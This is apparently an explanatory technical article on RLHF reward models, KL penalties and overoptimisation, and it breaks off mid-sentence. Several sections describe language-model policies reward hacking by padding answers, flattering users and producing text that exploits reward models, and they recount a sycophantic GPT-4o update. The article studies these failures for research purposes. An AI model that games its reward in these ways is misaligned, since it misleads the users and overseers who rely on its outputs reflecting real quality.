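# Maximising an unbounded reward in RLHF: KL penalties, bounded scores and matching the scores of preferred responses

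## How RLHF turns human preferences into a score to maximise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for producing one. One model writes answers, and a second, the reward model, gives each answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Training changes the first model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

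The reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, so its scores contain errors. The scores also have no natural maximum. Training that only maximises the score can therefore keep raising it after people would stop seeing any improvement in the responses.

### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet. Such a model is an awkward assistant. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a later model of the same kind. When given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and facts about the calendar.

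The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, deals with this by imitation. Hired labellers write good answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to predict them word by word. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

Writing ideal answers is slow, though, and for something like tone there is no single right answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives this as the reason for the second stage. Its example is a real case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. In answer A, GPT-4 said that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. In answer B, Flan-T5-XXL, a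 smaller model, said only "Jacob Zuma". The person comparing them preferred A.

Ouyang and colleagues collected judgements like this on 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They then trained the reward model, a language model whose last layer was replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. The model takes in a prompt and an answer, and training raises the score of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

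The third stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model generates an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each episode consists of one prompt and its answer, so training doesn't account for anything that comes after the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of this training stage. We measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

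The recipe worked well. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields a winner and a loser, and the third stage needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

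$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The first point of difference therefore raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while the next two together raise it by only 22.

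Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. On the South African pair, the loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.31 if it scores A higher by 1, and 0.05 if it scores A higher by 3.

Only the difference between the scores affects the result, because adding the same constant $c$ to both multiplies every term in the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. The formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. A score of 7 is therefore neither high nor low on its own. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant could also differ between prompts without changing the probability of their comparisons. This means that a poem and an answer to a tax question may not be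 equally good even if both score 4.

A score of 0 has no particular meaning unless someone gives it one. Ouyang and colleagues did this by shifting all the scores by the same constant before starting reinforcement learning, so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

### What PPO and GRPO do with the score

The two most common algorithms in this literature share a basic loop. The policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the expected score, and adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

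Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the most widely used method in RLHF, uses another model, the value function, to predict the final reward from the part of the answer written so far. PPO also limits how far a single batch of answers can move the policy. With the limit at 20%, if a word had a 10% probability when the policy wrote the answer, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 12%. The policy then writes a new batch, and the limit applies to its updated probabilities, so each step stays small but the policy can still move any distance over many steps.

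Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value function and so saves a good deal of memory and computation. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group supplies the expectation. In the formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

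its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 3 and 3. The average is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 101, 101, 103 and 103 give the same four advantages, and so do 10, 10, 30 and 30. An answer earns reinforcement by beating the others in its group, whether the group as a whole is dreadful or superb.

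### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, which can be measured and increased during training. The *true reward* is how well a response matches what people actually want. Nobody can measure that directly, so experiments usually use a stand-in, such as a larger "gold" reward model or a separate judge.

Reward models are imperfect proxies for human preferences partly because people disagree about which response is better. The labellers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a test that held out one group of labellers at a time, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the accuracy ceiling on older preference datasets at 60 to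 70%, also because annotators disagree.

Disagreement does not explain all of a reward model's errors. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs of answers in which one is worse for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in its code or a false statement. Small reward models got some sections entirely right, but on others the best scored about 75%. On a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, reward models score about 20 points lower on average. Such errors come from the reward model itself, and they are the ones a policy can exploit.

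The South African pair shows how they might arise. Answer A is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious than B. The reward model will rank this pair correctly whichever of those features it learns to reward. More comparisons help to separate the features, though perhaps not fully. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. If longer answers score higher, a policy can gain reward by padding its answers, which is easier than making them correct.

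This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing the task well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up justifications as examples. Lambert mentions an odder one, in which the policy repeats rare words that raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training.

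*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Usually the two rise together at first, which is why RLHF helps. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may still earn high scores on new prompts, even though those scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Testing it on new prompts with the same reward model may therefore not reveal the problem.

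### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Since trouble tends to come as the policy moves away from where it started, researchers need a measure of that movement. The standard one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a given prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give a response, with each response weighted by how often the policy produces it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

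Imagine that only answers A and B are possible. The reference policy gives each of them half the time, and after some training the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

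So KL divergence is asymmetric and therefore not a true distance, although it is often called one in the field. The two directions can give very different values. If the policy gave A every time, the first figure would be 0.69 nats and the second would be infinite, because the reference policy still produces an answer that the policy never does. RLHF mostly uses the first direction, which Lambert calls the reverse KL. It grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

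It is impossible to sum over every possible response, so the training code samples responses from the policy and averages the difference in log-probability between the two models. The difference for each response is the sum of the differences for its words, so even a small average difference of 0.05 nats per word comes to 10 nats over a 200-word answer.

Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for this drift from the reward, and most RLHF systems have done something similar. But KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of direction. If the policy above had moved to giving the wrong answer, B, 90% of the time, the divergence would still be 0.37 nats. The score is also little help in deciding when to stop training. If the labellers' demonstrations average 0, a policy whose answers average 0 already does as well, according to the reward model, as the people who wrote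 them. PPO and GRPO don't treat that point differently from any other. They still favour an answer that scores 1 over one that scores 0, and an answer that scores 8 over both, so training continues past it.

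## Why the score gives training no point at which to stop

The objective has no target, so training pushes the average score as high as possible, however high it already is. The score also has no upper limit. Separately, it contains errors, as a score with a limit, such as a mark out of ten, also can. A common explanation for why training runs past the level of the labellers' demonstrations is that the reward is unbounded, but this fails to separate these three facts.

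### Why the comparison loss sets no ceiling

The reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.05 when the winner scores 3 points more than the loser, 0.0025 when the gap is 6 points and 0.00005 when it is 10. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so a wider gap always lowers it further. If every judgement agrees, no finite gap is the best one. The scores can be any real numbers, which is why Lambert calls them "unbounded scores".

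When people disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. Suppose many people compare the same two answers and 73% prefer A. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1, where the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 73%. But with only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and only opposite judgements on similar pairs limit the gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities drifting towards 1 during training, and adds a term to the loss that makes the best gap finite. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward network, adds a penalty on large rewards for much the same reason.

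Even a modest gap between the two scores in every training pair wouldn't limit the scores of other answers. The loss depends only on answers that people have compared, but the reward model can score any text. An answer unlike any in the training data may score far above all of them.

Strictly speaking, the scores are bounded. A language model can only write texts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible responses is finite and one of them must have the highest score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) concede this in a footnote to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but still treat the scores as effectively unbounded if they get large enough and an unbounded distribution describes them well. The limit makes little practical difference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody knows the highest score among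 them, and the text that gets it needn't be a good answer.

### What a pure maximiser converges to

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, and the policy gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its average score is 1.77. Moving all the probability to the first answer raises the average to 2.0, and no other policy does as well, because any probability left on the other two pulls the average down. In general,

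$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;\le\; \max_y r(x, y),$$

with equality only when the policy puts all its probability on top-scoring responses. If there is a single top-scoring response, the best policy produces it every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They stress that it does not depend on errors in the reward. Even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, and one poem about autumn were the best possible, a pure maximiser would write that poem for everyone who asked. They allow that in translation one may want only the best output, but point out that a model that gives a full range of outputs also shows how certain it is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a maximiser also ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the scores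 differ by only 0.04, yet the maximiser never gives B.

An upper limit on the score would not prevent this. A sigmoid turns the three scores into 0.88, 0.87 and 0.73, and the first answer still scores highest. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves the pure maximiser with the same final policy, although it may change how quickly training gets there.

Real training stops long before full collapse, but it still shows a tendency towards it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising a reward made the output less fluent or more repetitive. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. In one of their better runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated point opened with the same line, even though the training objective included a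 term holding the policy near its starting point.

### Whether a missing limit does harm by itself

Leaving collapse aside, a score with no upper limit would be harmless if it had no errors. Every increase in the score would be an increase in the true reward, so there would be no reason to stop training.

A bounded score can still do harm if it contains errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A second model, the verifier, marked which items an answer satisfied. The reward was those items' share of the total weight, so it was always between 0 and 1. To check the verifier, they had three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers against the same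 rubrics.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, but the reward computed with the stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric items for which the policy had newly begun to earn credit. On medical questions, all three judges rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. The most common error was to credit a two-part item when the answer contained only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate verifier, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

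In every run, the training reward was at or near its highest at the final checkpoint. Someone watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200, even though the reward could never exceed 1.

An upper limit on the score restricts how much a single response can add to the average, which matters if a few responses have enormous errors. It doesn't give training a target or remove errors. For ordinary errors, the outcome depends on how they relate to the true reward.

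### When errors lower the true reward

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its mildest form needs only random noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus an error $Z$, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of a response whose proxy reward is $\hat{x}$:

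$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

This is the *regressional Goodhart identity*. If both averages are 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Under these distributions, an even split between true reward and error is about 55 times as likely as a true reward of 4 with no error, because two moderately unusual values are more common than one very unusual one.

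| Proxy reward | Expected true reward | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |

The proxy overstates the true reward by more and more, but the true reward keeps rising. With noisier scores, say an error variance of 3, it still rises by a quarter of a point for each point of proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that selecting for an ever higher proxy reward raises the expected true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward, its extreme values become rare fast enough, and the true reward itself has no upper limit.

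Independence is a strong assumption. A reward model that overrates padding makes its largest errors on padded answers, which tend to be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and keep the normal distributions. Let $a$ be the variance of the true reward, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is negative if worse answers tend to get more favourable errors. For each point of proxy reward, the expected true reward then changes by

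$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}.$$

They show that the true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward whenever the true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the true reward can fall as the proxy reward rises. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point.

This can explain a policy that gets worse from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some cases in which picking the highest-scoring response lowered the true reward as soon as there was more than one to choose from. But the formula describes a straight line, so it cannot produce the usual pattern, in which the true reward rises and then falls. That pattern requires the relation between the score and the true reward to change as the policy changes.

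Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. At first, the policy improves by writing fuller answers. Its answers then grow longer than any in the training data, and the score keeps rising even though the extra words add nothing. This failure of a proxy outside the range of its training data is called *extremal Goodhart*.

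### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI traced the rise and fall without paying human judges by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

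They optimised against the proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it counts as a new policy because the selected answers follow a different distribution. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

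One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many of them the gold score followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because for small changes KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They set the starting policy's score to 0. The curves that fitted best were

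$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The literature also uses $\beta$ for the coefficient of the KL penalty in the usual RLHF objective. That coefficient is a different quantity, and it was zero in most of these PPO runs.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For RL the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$.

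| | Peak at $d =$ | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score at $d =$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\alpha / \beta$ |
| RL | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the RL curve peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. By 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the peak score to 3.1, so a modest difference in the reward model can greatly change how far training can go before the gold score starts to fall.

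Gao and colleagues note that the RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either predicted later training worse or needed an extra constant. They tested the best-of-n formula more stringently. They chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

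Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the proxies, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In a separate test, KL penalties acted much like stopping early.

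PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of the $\beta$ term, which causes the fall, to extremal Goodhart. If that is right, it should help to train a new reward model now and then on the policy's latest answers. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The RL formula then gives a final gold score of

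$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. Two stages add $0.69\,\beta d$ and four add $1.39\,\beta d$, so each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount. This result comes from the fitted curve and was not tested.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is itself a reward model. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored highest a sentence about a pothole letting in water and damaging vehicles, and the gold model gave that sentence 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but leaves out any gap between the gold model and people's judgements.

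### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later work supports this rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it with open models and a different gold model, although the fall was easy to see in its best-of-n runs only when 25% of the labels were flipped at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, also found more reward hacking with noisier labels or less data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the early rise in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ from a simple model of choosing among responses, and relates how much KL divergence is useful to the amount of preference data.

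Overoptimisation can happen even without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons and scores each answer by the change in its log-probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In many of the runs that allowed more divergence, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the data.

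Their results also weaken the case for the exact RL formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The logarithm is a convenient description of the data, but nobody has shown that it reflects a law.

The claim that policy size hardly matters needs qualifying. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model overoptimised soonest. In DPO, however, the policy also serves as the reward model, so this may be the reward-model effect that Gao and colleagues had already seen. Raychev and colleagues used separate reward models, which were judges that read two stories and chose A or B, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about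 step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended at roughly step 460. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. These findings may be compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than training steps, because a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

Predicting which reward models will stay reliable under optimisation is also harder than it first seemed. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust. But Raychev and colleagues found that a judge with 79.2% accuracy on such comparisons trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Larger reward models aren't always more reliable either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs made up of a good response and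 one written to exploit reward models. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types of exploit than one with 3 billion. The smooth improvement with size that Gao and colleagues found came from models of one family trained on the same labels, and it doesn't seem to carry over to models built in different ways.

The same problem has occurred in a product. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made it agree with almost anything users said. It encouraged one user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Part of the reward came from a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, though some expert testers thought it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew it three days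 later.

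## What the KL penalty does to the trained policy

The usual way to restrain the policy is to charge it for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt, training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward of response $y$. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward that one nat of KL divergence costs. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has moved 10 nats needs an average score 1 point higher just to break even.

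In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this objective to train GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a descriptive style. They give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The third reason is that the labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic.

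### The policy that maximises the objective

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Writing the KL divergence out as a sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right].$$

Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

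This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already standard in control theory and statistics. In *Lecture 10* of the RLHF course, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference", meaning that training multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

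For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

Every $\beta$ points by which one response outscores another therefore multiply its odds against that response by $e$, about 2.7. Only differences in score matter, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a coefficient chosen for one reward model may be wrong for another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a variance of 1 before training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$ of 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models.

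A pure maximiser gives only the top-scoring response, even if 49% of people prefer another. The KL penalty prevents this. The two scores differ by 0.04, so if the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives them 51% and 49% of the time, matching people's preferences. At $\beta = 0.02$ the split is 88% to 12%.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

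Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy writes only two texts, equally often, and one has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other a 30% chance. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes them 75% and 25% of the time. These are the probabilities that the reference policy wrote each text, given that the text is inoffensive.

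A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. At $\beta = 0.5$ both chances are squared, as if two independent judges had given the same verdict, and the split becomes 90% to 10%. At $\beta = 0.02$ one score counts as much as fifty independent verdicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth, while a strong one amounts to making only a modest update.

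On this reading, a penalised policy can stay fluent and varied because it is an updated version of a model that already was. Korbak and colleagues also use the reading to distinguish failures where the target $\pi^*$ is bad from failures where training doesn't reach it. Reward hacking can be a failure of the target. If the reward model gives nonsense a high score, the target is a correct Bayesian update on false evidence, and better training only brings the policy closer to it.

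This reading fits unbounded scores less well. $e^{r}$ can be a probability only if $r$ is at most zero, which Korbak and colleagues assume in their proof. If the highest possible score is known, subtracting it from every score meets this condition without changing $\pi^*$. With a typical reward model nobody knows the highest score, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is only a weight. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account is of little use for choosing $\beta$.

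### Three responses, one of them an exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a better answer 29% of the time, and text that exploits the reward model 1% of the time. Their scores are 0, 1 and 5. The formula gives the following best policies.

| | Score | Reference | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
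| Plain answer | 0 | 70% | 64.7% | 23.5% | 0.3% |
| Better answer | 1 | 29% | 32.8% | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| Exploit | 5 | 1% | 2.5% | 49.9% | 98.7% |
| Average score | | 0.34 | 0.45 | 2.76 | 4.95 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.01 | 1.67 | 4.48 |

At $\beta = 5$ the exploit stays rare, but the probability of the better answer rises by less than four percentage points. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Without the exploit, $\beta = 0.5$ would have worked well, with the policy giving the better answer 75% of the time.

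Suppose the exploit is really worth 0, while the other two scores are right. The average true reward then equals the share of the better answer. As $\beta$ falls, it rises from 0.29 to a peak of 0.37 at a $\beta$ of about 1.75, then drops almost to zero. This rise and fall is a small example of overoptimisation. Even at the peak, the policy produces the exploit 13% of the time.

The exploit's score was an arbitrary choice, and a reward model with no upper limit could give it a higher one. If the score is $s$, the exploit takes half of the probability when

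$$s = \beta \log \frac{0.70 + 0.29\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.01}.$$

At $\beta = 5$, the policy gives the exploit 50% probability when its score is 23 and 99.5% when its score is 50. Raising $\beta$ to 100 raises the score needed for 50% to 460. So for any fixed $\beta$, a large enough finite score overcomes the penalty.

A small lead in score can be enough for exploits to make up half of the trained policy's responses. If a class of exploits has a total reference probability of $p$ and everything else scores about the same, the lead needed is roughly $\beta \log(1/p)$. Ouyang and colleagues found that values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT. At $\beta = 0.02$, exploits that the reference policy writes once in a million responses need a lead of 0.28 points.

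InstructGPT didn't turn into a generator of exploits, partly because training moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ but may not reach it. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and the policy may never produce a one-in-a-million exploit. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between their trained policy's score and that of $\pi^*$ on a task where they knew the reward function. They estimated the score of $\pi^*$ by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policy still fell well short of that score, though more training closed most of the gap. Some of the safety of a small $\beta$ may therefore come from incomplete training, and a longer run or a better optimiser would reduce that safety.

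### How far the penalty lets the policy move

The penalty does guarantee something. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so its value under the objective is simply its average score. The best policy must do at least as well:

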